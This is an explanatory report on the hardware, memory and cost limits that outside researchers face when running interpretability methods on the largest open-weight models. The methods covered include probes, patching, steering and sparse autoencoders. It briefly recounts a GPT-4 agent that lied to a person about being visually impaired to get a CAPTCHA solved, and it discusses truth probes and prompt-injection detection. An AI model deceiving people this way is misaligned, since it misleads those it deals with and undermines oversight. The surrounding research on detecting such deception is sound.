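# Compute and Memory Limits on Outside Interpretability Research into the Largest Open-Weight Models

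## Studying a model from the inside when its weights are public

An open-weight model is an AI model with trained parameters (weights) that anyone can download and run. Meta, OpenAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI have all published language models this way. Between receiving a prompt and producing an answer, a model computes a series of vectors called activations. These pass through the machine's memory, so someone who runs the model on their own hardware can record them, compare them across prompts, or overwrite them to see how the answer changes. Any method that does one of these things is activation-level analysis. Such analysis is basic to interpretability research, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the effort to find out what models learn and why they behave as they do, instead of only watching their outputs. In practice, few people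 outside the companies that build the largest open-weight models can do this kind of work on them.

Interest in studying models from the inside comes partly from safety concerns. In 2023 OpenAI documented a GPT-4 agent that got a person to solve a CAPTCHA for it by claiming to be a human with impaired vision. The agent's private scratchpad showed that the claim was a lie, but a model need not write down that it is lying. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) starts from that case and asks the narrower question of whether a language model's activations indicate that a statement is false when the model processes it. Its experiments on Meta's Llama 2 models use four of the six standard methods.

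### One token's path through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Given a sentence such as "The city of Chicago is in Canada," one of Marks and Tegmark's test sentences, the software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then looks up each token's embedding, a vector of several thousand numbers. The embedding is the starting value of the token's residual stream, a vector that every layer reads from and adds to.

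Each layer adds to it twice. The attention step lets a token draw on the vectors of the tokens before it, so that information about "Chicago" can reach "Canada" and the full stop. The feed-forward step, or MLP, then transforms each token's vector separately. Barez and colleagues write the two steps, leaving out a rescaling operation, as

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

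where $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$. Since every component only adds, the vector at any depth equals the embedding plus everything the earlier components have written. After the last layer an "unembedding" matrix turns the vector into one score per word-piece in the vocabulary, and those scores become the probabilities of the next token.

A researcher can read or change the values a model computes at any of these points: the residual stream after a given layer, the output of the attention step, the individual units (neurons) inside the feed-forward step, or the final scores. The usual tool is a hook, a function that the software calls whenever a chosen component runs. It can copy the component's activations or replace them before the next step. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) gives a six-line example for Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model.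 While the model processes the words "The truth is the", the hook sets three neurons in a middle layer to 10, and the model continues with "lie" instead of "truth".

### Six methods and one false statement

Marks and Tegmark's prompt begins with two statements about cities, one labelled TRUE and the other FALSE. It ends with "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:" and the model has to supply the label.

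They used activation patching, which replaces an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from another, to locate the relevant information. They ran the prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which makes the statement true, and saved the residual stream at every token and layer. Then they reran the Chicago prompt, swapping in a single saved vector each time, and measured how far the swap moved the model from FALSE towards TRUE. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, three groups of vectors mattered. The first lay over the city name and probably just encodes the city. The second lay over the end of the statement, including the full stop, and the third held the model's answer.

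The logit lens applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream partway through the model, skipping the remaining layers. For the last group of vectors, the top candidates are "true", "True" and "TRUE". Barez and colleagues point out that earlier layers may hold information in a form the unembedding matrix cannot decode, so finding nothing with the lens is only weak evidence that the information is absent.

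The remaining vectors are those at the end of the statement, which come before any answer. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on these, which are small classifiers that read a property off activations. Their simplest probe subtracts the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones, and scores a new statement by how far its activation points along the resulting direction, $\theta = \mu^+ - \mu^-$. Probes trained only on comparisons between numbers ("larger than", "smaller than") classified statements about Spanish vocabulary with over 95% accuracy in both the 13-billion and the 70-billion-parameter models. Plausibility alone does not explain this, because a probe trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on some of the test sets. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports 94% accuracy for a similar classifier on layer 12 of Llama-3-8B.

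An accurate probe shows that information is present in a model's activations, but not that the model uses it. Steering, which adds a vector to the activations during a run, can test whether it does. Marks and Tegmark added the truth direction at the end of false statements about Spanish words and measured the effect on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means that the model calls the false statement TRUE as confidently as it does a true one. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the difference-of-averages direction, trained on city statements and their negations, scored 0.85. A direction from logistic regression on the same data scored only 0.33, although the two probes classify the Spanish statements about equally well. Probes with nearly the same accuracy can therefore differ greatly in how much their directions affect what the model says, and researchers can detect this only by changing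 activations as well as reading them.

Marks and Tegmark did not use gradient attribution, but it fits the same example. The researcher picks one number to explain, say the gap between the scores for TRUE and FALSE, and computes its gradient: how much it would change if each activation moved slightly. Multiplying each gradient by the difference between the Toronto and Chicago activations gives an estimate of what patching would do,

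$$s \approx \frac{\partial M}{\partial h}\cdot\left(h_{\text{Toronto}} - h_{\text{Chicago}}\right),$$

with $M$ the number to explain. Two forward runs and one backward run yield this estimate for every component at once, where patching needs a run for each. The price is accuracy, since the formula treats the model as if it were linear.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is useful when the researcher does not know beforehand what to look for. It is a separate network trained to rewrite an activation as the sum of a few "features" from a dictionary much larger than the activation. People name the features by looking at the texts that activate them most. In the Chicago case, a researcher would check whether any feature activates on false statements in general, and then steer with it. The steering test is necessary because, as Barez and colleagues warn, many features may be illusory or play no causal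 part.

This work has not produced a lie detector. Marks and Tegmark used simple, uncontroversial statements and say they cannot separate "true" from "commonly believed". Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that truth probes generalize to most kinds of statement but fail on sycophantic lying, where a model goes along with a user's false claim.

Results also depend on the size of the model, so access to large ones matters. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, true and false "larger than" statements separate along one direction and "smaller than" statements along the opposite one. In the 70-billion-parameter model they share a direction. The smaller model may still have a truth direction common to both, since probes trained on the two kinds together also worked on statements about Spanish vocabulary, as in the larger one. Marks and Tegmark's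 explanation is that a more prominent feature masks this direction. That feature correlates with truth in one kind of statement and with falsehood in the other, so a researcher who trained a probe on only one kind in the smaller model could mistake it for truth. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, tested truth probes on seven sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, training each probe on up to a million labelled examples. The share of true–false pairs that the probe ranked incorrectly fell from 18% at half a billion parameters to 5.6% at 72 billion, or by about 14% with each doubling in size.

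### Why a text API is not enough

Companies sell access to their models through an API, an interface that takes in text and returns text, sometimes with the probabilities of the output tokens. The model runs on the company's servers and its activations stay there, so a customer can test only the output, for example by asking whether Chicago is in Canada. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues note that commercial APIs give no access to intermediate activations or gradients. All six methods need at least one of these.

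Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, sort the access researchers may need into five categories: sampling outputs, fine-tuning, inspecting internals, modifying internals, and background information such as the training data. From a review of published papers and interviews with researchers, they concluded that interpretability is among the areas that need the most access, since it often requires both inspecting and modifying internals. The logit lens, probes and SAEs require only inspection, gradient attribution also requires the gradients, and steering and patching require modification.

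A developer could in principle give outsiders full access to a model's internals without releasing the weights. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) uses "grey-box" for limited access to internals such as activations, and "white-box" for full access. But *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes both as highly limited for outsiders at present and dependent on the developer's discretion, so outsiders need permission to study a closed model from the inside.

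Researchers who download a model's weights can run the whole computation on hardware they control. They can apply any interpretability method by writing the right hook or running a backward pass, and the developer cannot change the model halfway through a study. Researchers who use a hosted copy can use these methods only if the host gives them access to the model's internals.

### Mixture of experts

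The Llama 2 models are dense, meaning that every token passes through all the weights in every layer. The largest open-weight models are instead mixtures of experts (MoE). Each MoE layer contains many separate feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small component called the router picks a few of them for each token. In K3, the model whose layers *GC-MoE K3* (2026) analyses, the router turns a token's vector of 7,168 numbers into 896 scores, one per expert. The token goes to the 16 highest-scoring experts and to two shared experts that process every token.

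A mixture-of-experts model's total parameters are all the weights it has, and its active parameters are those it uses for any one token. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 30.5 billion total and 3.3 billion active parameters, according to *Pruning and Distilling Mixture-of-Experts into Dense Language Models* (2026). The gap is wider in larger models. *Beyond Query Memorization* (2026) lists 671 billion total and 37 billion active parameters for DeepSeek-V3.1, and 1 trillion total and 32 billion active for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, both from 2025. These models need little compute per token for their size because only the active parameters are used, but their memory needs depend on the total because the next token may need any of the experts.

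An MoE model still has a residual stream, so probes and steering vectors that work on it carry over. The expert layers are harder to study because each expert produces activations only for the tokens routed to it, so collecting data on a rarely chosen expert requires running a lot of text. Interventions can also have a side effect that doesn't occur in dense models. Routers take the residual stream as input, so a steering vector added in one layer may change which experts later layers use.

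### Release and access

*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes release from access, which debates about open models often treat as the same thing. Release is whether a component, such as the weights, is available at all, while access is whether people have what they need to use it. The paper divides access into resourcing (hardware and money), technical usability (skills, tools and interfaces) and utility (whether the system does what the user needs, for instance in their language). One of its examples is an open-weight model that needs so much computing power that many researchers cannot use it. For Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest open model of 2024, the paper puts the cost of the graphics processors (GPUs) alone at $200,000 or more.

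An ordinary text API hides the activations of an open-weight model as completely as those of a closed one. Companies other than Meta host Llama 3.1 405B and sell access cheaply, at $5 per million input tokens in early 2025, but interpretability researchers still need their own hardware or a service built to give access to activations.

Compute and memory limits affect some outside researchers more than others. An outside researcher is anyone who studies a model without working for its developer, so Wei, who works at Anthropic, is an outsider to Alibaba's Qwen. Solaiman and colleagues report that computing resources are heavily concentrated in industry, which can put academia at a disadvantage. A university group typically shares a cluster with other departments, and its students load the weights and fix the software themselves. Nonprofits such as EleutherAI tend to depend on grants and on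 donated or rented machines. A government institute, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, has a public budget and its own engineers, and may also be able to negotiate deeper access to closed models. A well-funded company can rent the GPUs and hire people to run them if the research justifies the expense. These categories are rough, and a rich university laboratory may be better off than a small company.

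An outside researcher who wants to repeat the Chicago experiment on a model with a trillion parameters can download the weights, use the method Marks and Tegmark published, and write the hook in a few lines of code. The researcher also needs enough memory and compute to run the model.

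## Memory needed to load the largest open-weight models

A GPU works at full speed only on numbers that sit in its own memory. This memory is fast but small: an NVIDIA H100, a common GPU in research clusters, has 80 gigabytes (GB). One server, or node, usually contains four or eight GPUs. To run a model at full speed, a researcher needs enough of them for their combined memory to hold

$$\text{memory} = \frac{\text{total parameters} \times \text{bits per weight}}{8} + \text{key-value cache} + \text{working space}.$$

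The weights usually take up by far the most memory. Meta published Llama 3.1 405B at 16 bits per weight, so its 405 billion weights fill 810 GB, more than the 640 GB on a node of eight H100s. Rounding each weight to 8 bits would halve the memory the weights need, and rounding to 4 bits would halve it again.

The key-value cache serves the attention step. Each attention layer computes two sets of numbers for every token, the keys and the values, and later tokens draw on them. The software stores them because recomputing them for every new token would be slow. In ordinary attention the cache grows with the length of the text:

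$$\text{bytes per token} = 2 \times \text{attention layers} \times \text{key-value heads} \times \text{numbers per head} \times \text{bytes per number}.$$

The model card for Alibaba's Qwen3.8, one of the largest open-weight models, lists 23 layers of ordinary attention, each with four key-value heads of dimension 256. At two bytes per number, the key-value cache for these layers takes 94 kilobytes per token, or 25 GB for a text of 262,144 tokens, the longest the model handles without special settings. The other 69 layers use a form of attention whose stored state stays the same size however long the text gets. A thirty-token prompt needs less than 3 MB of key-value cache, but a researcher who runs a thousand transcripts of 10,000 tokens at once needs over 900 GB for the cache alone.

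Working space includes memory for the current activations, the buffers GPUs use to exchange results, and the GPU's own software. The amount depends on the program and its settings. Loading a model and reading the log is the most reliable way to find out how much it needs.

### Why a mixture of experts saves computation but not memory

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a mixture-of-experts model with 2.8 trillion total and 104 billion active parameters, in July 2026. Its model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 93 layers, 92 of which contain 896 experts each. If each expert has the usual three matrices, each 3,584 by 3,072, it holds 33 million weights. The experts in all 92 layers would then hold 2.72 trillion weights, or roughly 97% of the model.

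In K3, the 16 experts that a token uses in each layer total 49 billion weights across the model. The parts that every token uses, such as attention and the two shared experts, bring the number of active weights to 104 billion. A model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per active weight for each token, so K3 needs about a quarter as much computation per token as Llama 3.1 405B, although it has seven times as many weights.

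To run at full speed, the software has to keep every expert in GPU memory, including the 880 in each layer that a given token does not use. This is because the router selects a token's experts only when the token reaches the layer. If the router spread tokens evenly, a text of 100 tokens would use about 84% of the experts in each layer, and a text of 200 tokens about 97%. Real routing is less even, but any passage of ordinary length still uses a large part of the model.

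### The sizes of the models

At 4 bits per weight, the formula gives 1.4 terabytes (TB) for K3. The actual download is larger. Hyperstack, a company that rents out GPUs, added up the file sizes for *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026) and got 1,560.94 GB.

The extra 160 GB comes from two details of the file format. K3's 4-bit format, MXFP4, stores one 8-bit scaling factor for every 32 weights, so each weight takes 4.25 bits. Moonshot also left some parts of the model at higher precision, including attention and the shared experts, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model*. The 2.72 trillion expert weights take 1.446 TB at 4.25 bits each, and the remaining 55 billion or so take 0.111 TB at 16 bits each. The total, 1.557 TB, is within 0.3% of Hyperstack's measurement. The formula is therefore accurate when applied to each part of the model at that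 part's own precision.

The table gives the size of four models at the precision in which their developers released them. Only the figure for K3 was measured. The others come from the formula and are slightly too low, for the reasons just given. The last column counts nodes of eight H200 GPUs, each with 141 GB of memory, for a total of 1,128 GB per node.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Bits per weight | Weights | Nodes of 8 H200 |
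|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 405 billion | 16 | 810 GB | 1 |
| DeepSeek R1 (2025) | 671 billion | 37 billion | 8 | 671 GB | 1 |
| Kimi K2.5 (2026) | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 4 | 500 GB | 1 |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 4 (experts) | 1,561 GB | 2 |

Kimi K2.5 illustrates how much memory to allow beyond the formula's estimate. The developers of vLLM, a widely used inference engine (software that runs a model at high speed for many requests at once), publish recipes for loading particular models. *Kimi K2.6*, their recipe for K2.5's same-sized successor, specifies about 640 GB in total, 140 GB more than the formula gives for the weights. A node of eight H200s has more than enough memory for that, and the Bulgarian supercomputing centre Discoverer has published a guide to running K2.5 on one, *Serving Kimi K2.5 on DGX H200 with vLLM and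 SLURM*.

Two other Chinese models fall between K2.5 and K3 in size. One is DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion total parameters, according to Prothom Alo's *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model*. It would need 0.8 TB at 4 bits, which fits on one H200 node, or 1.6 TB at 8 bits, which requires two nodes.

The other is Qwen3.8, with 2.4 trillion total and 95 billion active parameters. Alibaba announced it on 2 August 2026 and released the weights within a week, as *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* reported. Even at 4 bits, the weights take 1.2 TB, slightly more memory than an H200 node has. At 16 bits they take 4.8 TB, which requires five nodes. Unlike the version Alibaba sells, the downloadable model handles only text, not images, and always reasons before it answers.

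In October 2026, Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of K3, and promised to release the weights by 4 November (Moonshot AI, *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*). TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported the release on 5 November. The weights are now on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, where Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page lists 2.8 trillion parameters. K3 has the same number of parameters, so K3.1 Pro needs about the same memory at the same precision.

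Memory needs have grown more slowly than parameter counts. Kimi K2.5 has two and a half times as many parameters as Llama 3.1 405B, yet its weights take less space because Moonshot released them at 4 bits. K3's files are larger than Llama's, but only about twice as large. Over the same period, the memory of a new eight-GPU node rose from 640 GB with H100s to 2,304 GB with NVIDIA's B300s. A group that can always get the newest node is therefore somewhat better off than in 2024, when Llama 3.1 405B at full precision needed two nodes. Groups still using the H100s they bought then are worse off.

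### How many nodes Kimi K3 needs

The smallest number of nodes that can hold K3's weights is 1,561 GB divided by the memory of one node, rounded up, though a working setup may need more.

| Node | GPU memory per node | Nodes to hold the weights | Nodes in a working setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 GH200 (96 GB each) | 384 GB | 5 | 8 |
| 8 H100 (80 GB each) | 640 GB | 3 | 4 |
| 8 H200 (141 GB each) | 1,128 GB | 2 | 2 |
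| 8 B200 (192 GB each) | 1,536 GB | 2 | 2 |
| 8 B300 (288 GB each) | 2,304 GB | 1 | 1 |

A single node of the newest type can hold K3. Spheron, another GPU-rental company, calculates that eight B300s have about 743 GB left after loading the weights. The official recipe, vLLM's *Kimi-K3* (2026), lists a minimum of eight GPUs of this generation, either NVIDIA's GB300 or AMD's MI355X. SemiAnalysis reports that Moonshot recommends 64 or more GPUs, but a researcher who runs one experiment at a time has little use for a system that large.

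K3 does not fit on one node of slightly older hardware. Eight B200s have 25 GB less memory than it needs, so Google Cloud spreads it over two such nodes. vLLM's recipe also uses two nodes for the H200.

The weights would fit on three H100 nodes (24 GPUs), but Hyperstack used four (32 GPUs). It split every layer across all the GPUs, which works only if the number of GPUs divides both K3's 96 attention heads and the 7,168 numbers in each token's vector. Both 16 and 32 meet this condition, but 24 does not divide 7,168. The same condition applies to the GH200, a chip found in several public supercomputers. Four GH200 nodes (16 GPUs) would have 1,536 GB, which is 25 GB too little, as with the B200s, so the model would need eight nodes (32 GPUs).

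There is a way around the rule. Lambda, which also rents out GPUs, gives each of its two B200 nodes a different set of layers, so that the number of GPUs has to fit K3's dimensions only within a node. Even then, three H100 nodes would probably be too few. Hyperstack's log from 28 July 2026 shows where the memory went on each of its 32 GPUs:

| Use | Memory per GPU |
|---|---|
| Weights | 59.6 GB |
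| Key-value cache and other attention state | 7.0 GB |
| Other working space | 1.2 GB |
| Free | 10.3 GB |

Splitting the files equally would have put 45.4 GB on each GPU in the same units, so the weights took up nearly a third more than the formula predicts. Inference engines often keep some weights whole on every GPU instead of splitting them, which may account for the difference. With three nodes, each GPU's equal share would be about 61 GB, leaving 18 GB for everything else. In the four-node run, everything beyond the equal share, including the extra weights, took 22 GB. Careful settings might save the missing 4 GB or so, but a researcher who has booked three nodes should not rely on that.

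Hyperstack describes K3's million-token context as intact on this cluster. The log shows that the server accepted that setting, but the cache had room for only 140,352 tokens across all requests combined. At the same rate, a million tokens would need about 27 GB on each GPU, far more than was free. This limit wouldn't affect an experiment on short statements, but it would rule out one on very long agent transcripts.

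These counts assume that the software can run the model while its weights stay in 4-bit form in memory. H100s have no circuits for K3's 4-bit format, so Hyperstack used a routine that expands each block of weights to 16 bits during the multiplication and then discards the expanded copy. Research code without such a routine has to expand the whole model first, to about 5.6 TB. That requires nine H100 nodes, five H200 nodes with almost no memory to spare, or three B300 nodes.

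### What the nodes cost to rent

Hyperstack paid its own spot rate of $64 an hour for the four H100 nodes, or $16 per node and $2 per GPU. Spot machines are surplus ones that the company rents out cheaply and may take back at any time, so a long experiment has to save its results as it runs. One vendor's price from July 2026 is not enough to tell whether that year's shortage of memory chips has made GPUs more expensive to rent.

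Much of the rental cost is for time when the model is not running an experiment. Each of the four nodes needed its own copy of the files, and downloading them took about 32 minutes. Starting the model took another 11 minutes, including more than five to move the weights into GPU memory. At $64 an hour, the researcher has spent about $46 before the first prompt. A 40-hour week costs $2,560, and a month of continuous use costs about $46,000. The hourly charge also applies while a student looks for a bug in a hook. Storage costs extra, although a shared disk can avoid the need for four copies. Lambda sets aside about 1.9 TB on a shared disk for K3.

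At these prices, many research groups can afford a single afternoon with K3. If the code works the first time, a test like the one on the Chicago statement would take no more than an hour. A project that needs the model every day for several months would cost more than many academic groups can spend on one paper.

### Running a model that does not fit

A researcher with too little GPU memory can use offloading, which keeps some or all of the weights elsewhere and copies them to the GPU when they are needed. This works because a transformer runs one layer at a time, and a single layer of K3 takes up only about 17 GB. One H100 can load a layer, apply it to every token, and discard it before loading the next. Hugging Face's Transformers library has an automatic setting that fills the GPUs first, then the computer's ordinary memory, then the disk. The sample code on the download page for K3.1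 Pro uses this setting, although offloading works better with some low-precision formats than with others.

The price is time. A fast solid-state disk delivers about 7 GB per second, so reading K3's 1.56 TB once takes

$$\frac{1{,}560\ \text{GB}}{7\ \text{GB/s}} \approx 220\ \text{seconds}.$$

An H100 reads its own memory several hundred times faster than that.

Ordinary memory is a better place for the weights than disk if there is enough of it. The H200 node in Discoverer's guide has 2 TB, more than K3 needs. It could hold about 1,000 GB of the weights on the GPUs and the other 560 GB in ordinary memory. At 50 GB per second, a realistic speed for one GPU's connection, copying those 560 GB takes 11 seconds, or less if the eight GPUs each copy a share at the same time. The node also has eight data disks. If each delivers 7 GB per second and the software reads them all at once, a full pass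 over K3's weights takes 28 seconds, compared with 220 with one disk.

How much these delays matter depends on how many passes the experiment needs. Suppose a researcher wants to train a truth probe on K3 with 1,000 short statements. The model does not have to generate text, so all the statements can be processed in one pass. Between layers, the GPU has to keep one vector per token, or 430 megabytes for 30,000 tokens. K3 needs a few times more than this because its layers also use the outputs of earlier groups of layers. Reading the weights from one disk takes just under four minutes, and the arithmetic should add less than a minute on a single H100. In principle, a researcher with one GPU and a large disk could collect the activations for a probe on a 2.8-trillion-parameter model in about five minutes. Each layer would run entirely on one GPU, so the hooks would be much like those for a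 small model.

Generating text is far slower, because each new token depends on the one before it and needs its own pass. K3 always reasons before it answers, and its reasoning and answer can easily total 10,000 tokens. At 220 seconds per token, that takes more than 25 days. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) reports that K3 generates 118 tokens per second for a single user on 16 NVIDIA GB300s. At that speed, the same output takes under a minute and a half.

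The mixture-of-experts design reduces how much must be read from disk, because a single new token uses only 16 experts per layer. If the 111 GB of weights that every token uses stay on two H100s, and the software reads only the chosen experts from disk, it reads 26 GB per token instead of 1,560 GB. Reading 26 GB takes about 3.7 seconds, so the 10,000-token answer takes about ten hours.

The advantage shrinks when the model generates many answers at once, because different answers use different experts. With 100 answers in progress, each step would use about 84% of the experts in every layer if routing were even, so the software would again have to read most of the model. The batch would take about 20 days.

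Too little GPU memory often slows a project, and whether it stops the project depends on the experiment. A researcher can test whether K3 represents the falsehood of a statement with one pass, or a few dozen, on borrowed or inadequate hardware. Testing whether steering makes K3 more honest over hundreds of long answers, at several strengths and in several layers, requires generating millions of tokens, so the whole model has to be in GPU memory.

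## What activation-level analyses cost beyond running the model

Once a model is running, the resources an analysis needs depend on how much text the model has to process and what else the researcher has to store or train. The table gives rough figures for Kimi K2 Thinking, the reasoning version of Moonshot AI's trillion-parameter K2. It has 61 layers and a residual stream 7,168 numbers wide.

| Method | Runs of the model | What else it needs |
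|---|---|---|
| Logit lens, probe, steering | About one per text | Very little |
| Activation patching | One per site tested: 6,100 for every layer and token of a 100-token prompt | Very little |
| Gradient attribution | Two forward and one backward per pair of prompts | Memory for intermediate values in every layer |
| Sparse autoencoder or transcoder | One over billions of tokens | Tens of terabytes of disk per layer, and a second network with billions of weights |
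| Retraining the model | Forward and backward over all the training text | About 12 TB of GPU memory |

Gradient attribution takes far less computing time than patching every site, but it needs more memory, so a researcher whose GPUs are nearly full may still prefer patching.

### Logit lens, probes and steering

The logit lens needs no training, because it reuses the model's own unembedding matrix. But in Llama 3.3 70B that matrix holds about 1.05 billion weights, so applying it to every token after each of the 80 layers takes more arithmetic than running the model. Researchers usually look at only a few tokens, such as the last ones in the Chicago prompt, which adds little computation.

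Training a probe requires running the model once over the labelled examples. The classifier for one layer of K2 has about 7,000 weights, few enough to train on a laptop. The researcher can save a single vector per example, which takes up 14 kilobytes at two bytes per number. A million examples, the most that Wu and Wei used, fill 14 GB per layer, or 875 GB for all 61 layers.

Steering adds one vector of 7,168 numbers at one layer, which takes negligible compute compared with applying the 32 billion weights that each token uses. The extra compute comes from repeating the experiment. A researcher who tries a vector at ten layers and five strengths has to generate every answer 50 times.

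### Activation patching and its gradient shortcut

Patching needs a separate run for each site, meaning one component at one token. Testing the residual stream at all 61 layers and every token of a 100-token prompt takes 61 × 100 = 6,100 runs, which process 610,000 tokens. *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, the interpretability company Goodfire's account of its work on K2 Thinking, reports 14,000 tokens per second on a node of eight GPUs. If patched runs were as fast, the test would take about 44 seconds.

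The researcher can also skip part of each run. A patch in layer 40 doesn't change the results from earlier layers, and a patch at the 60th token doesn't change the results for the 59 tokens before it. Saving and reusing those results cuts the work to about a quarter.

Analyzing a single short prompt is therefore practical even on a very large model, but more prompts or longer texts take far more time. Without that reuse, a thousand prompts of the same length take 12 hours at Goodfire's speed. One transcript of 10,000 tokens takes five days, because a text 100 times as long has 100 times as many sites and each run is 100 times as long. Patching smaller components also takes more runs. In Kimi K3, each token uses 16 routed experts in each of 92 layers, so patching each expert's output separately in a 100-token prompt takes 147,200 runs. The finest division is into single neurons at single tokens,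 and *AtP* (2024) puts the number of these sites in the best models at billions or more.

Gradient attribution estimates the results of all these runs from two forward passes and, as *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) notes, one ordinary backward pass. When the weights stay fixed, a backward pass takes about as much arithmetic as a forward pass, so the estimate takes roughly as much computation as three runs instead of 6,100.

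The backward pass needs more memory because it works from the last layer to the first. To calculate how a change in a layer's input would affect the output, the software needs the values that layer computed during the forward pass. An ordinary run can discard those values as soon as the next layer has used them.

For K2, storing one residual-stream vector per layer takes 0.87 MB per token. Each layer also computes attention vectors and the hidden values of each chosen expert, which together might amount to 20 times as many numbers. On that guess, storing these values for a backward pass takes under 2 GB for a 100-token prompt, which is easy to find, and about 175 GB for a 10,000-token transcript. Gradient checkpointing saves only the input to each layer and recomputes the rest during the backward pass. This reduces the 175 GB to about 9 GB, plus the working memory for one layer, but requires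 one more forward pass. Many inference engines can't run a backward pass, so the researcher may also have to use slower software.

The estimate can be badly wrong where a model's response to a patch is strongly nonlinear. The errors may be concentrated in a few components, however. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that four components carried 80% of the error in GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019. Errors on one set of prompts also predicted errors on another, so a researcher can identify the unreliable components on a few prompts and patch only those exactly. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) instead corrects the estimate for curvature, with one further calculation that takes about as much compute as a few more passes. Other variants repeat the forward and backward passes several times. The compute they need does not depend on the number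 of sites either, according to *Beyond Patching* (2026), while exact patching of the connections between components takes about 10,000 runs even in the smallest GPT-2.

### Trained lenses

The logit lens often decodes early layers poorly. A trained lens first passes the activation through a translator, a matrix that converts it into a form the unembedding matrix can decode. The training target is the model's own final prediction, so training needs no labeled examples. The translators are large, since a full translator for a vector of $d$ numbers has $d^2 + d$ parameters and the researcher needs one for each place in the model.

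In *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026) wanted to train 482 lenses for Llama 3.3 70B: six per layer, covering the residual stream, attention and MLP, plus two more. Full translators would have had 32 billion parameters, almost half as many as the model. Training them with Adam, the standard algorithm, would have taken 12 bytes of memory per parameter: two for the parameter, two for its gradient and eight for two running averages. The total would have been 388 GB, but their setup required all of it to fit on a single 40 GB GPU.

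Their method, OmniLens, limits each translator to a small correction:

$$L = I + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA.$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, $\alpha$ is a fixed scale, and $A$ and $B$ are thin matrices, where $A$ has $r$ rows and $B$ has $r$ columns. Each translator has $2dr + d$ parameters. With $r = 64$, the whole set of translators shrank to half a billion parameters and 6.1 GB.

OmniLens also saves memory by comparing the lens with the model on only part of the vocabulary. On GPT-2, using the 256 most likely words lowered peak memory from 16.3 to 4.7 GB. The saving mattered less on the 70-billion-parameter model, where training with the full vocabulary needed 35.5 GB and would have fit in memory anyway.

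The smaller lenses lose some accuracy in early layers. At the first layer of GPT-2, a rank-64 lens and a full one agreed on the most likely next word 57% of the time, compared with 89% at the last layer. Whether training a lens is worthwhile depends on the task. Pettyjohn and colleagues used lenses to detect prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in a text. On five easy tasks, the logit lens, which needs no training, did as well as the trained lens in the 70-billion-parameter model. On a set of science questions, the logit lens scored 0.68 and the trained lens 0.80, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

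Pettyjohn and colleagues also ran OmniLens on Llama 3.1 405B, but only for eight training steps of about five and a half minutes each, on 96 GPUs with 40 GB of memory each. The run showed that the software works at this size but, as they say, not that the lenses are any good. OmniLens shrinks what a researcher trains on top of the model, but the researcher still needs enough memory to hold the model itself.

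### Collecting activations for a sparse autoencoder

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) need far more computing resources than the methods above because they train on so much data. An SAE can learn a feature only if the feature occurs in its training activations. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov, 2026) gives the chance that a sample of $U$ tokens misses a feature as $(1-p)^U$, where $p$ is the fraction of tokens in which the feature occurs and the tokens are assumed to be independent. A feature that occurs once in ten million tokens would be absent from 37% of samples of ten million tokens. In real text, the chance of missing a feature tends to be higher because neighbouring tokens resemble each other.

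Early SAEs took little compute to train. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) used 5 to 50 million activations from small models, and each training run took less than an hour on one GPU. Goodfire judged that K2 Thinking needed billions of activations, because a larger model encodes more concepts and finer distinctions, and collected activations for 3 billion tokens.

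The disk space follows from

$$\text{bytes} = \text{tokens} \times \text{layers} \times \text{width} \times \text{bytes per number}.$$

For one layer of K2 at two bytes per number, this gives 3 billion × 7,168 × 2, or 43 TB. Goodfire reports about 33 TB after compression. All 61 layers would take up 2.6 petabytes (2,600 TB) uncompressed, or about 2 petabytes with the same compression. The activations of one layer take up roughly 50 times as much space as the model's weights.

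At 14,000 tokens per second, one node takes about 60 hours to process 3 billion tokens. Goodfire used ten nodes and finished in six hours, and it estimates that a simpler approach on the same hardware would have taken close to a week. At Hyperstack's spot rate of $16 per node-hour for H100s, 60 node-hours cost under $1,000, though a node with comfortable room for K2 would cost somewhat more. An outside group can therefore afford the computing time for one layer, and most of the difficulty is in getting the software to run that fast.

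Saving activations from every layer would be much harder, even though the model would not have to process any more text. One layer produces about 150 MB of compressed activations per second on each node. All 61 layers together produce more than 9 GB per second, which is faster than a good solid-state disk can write.

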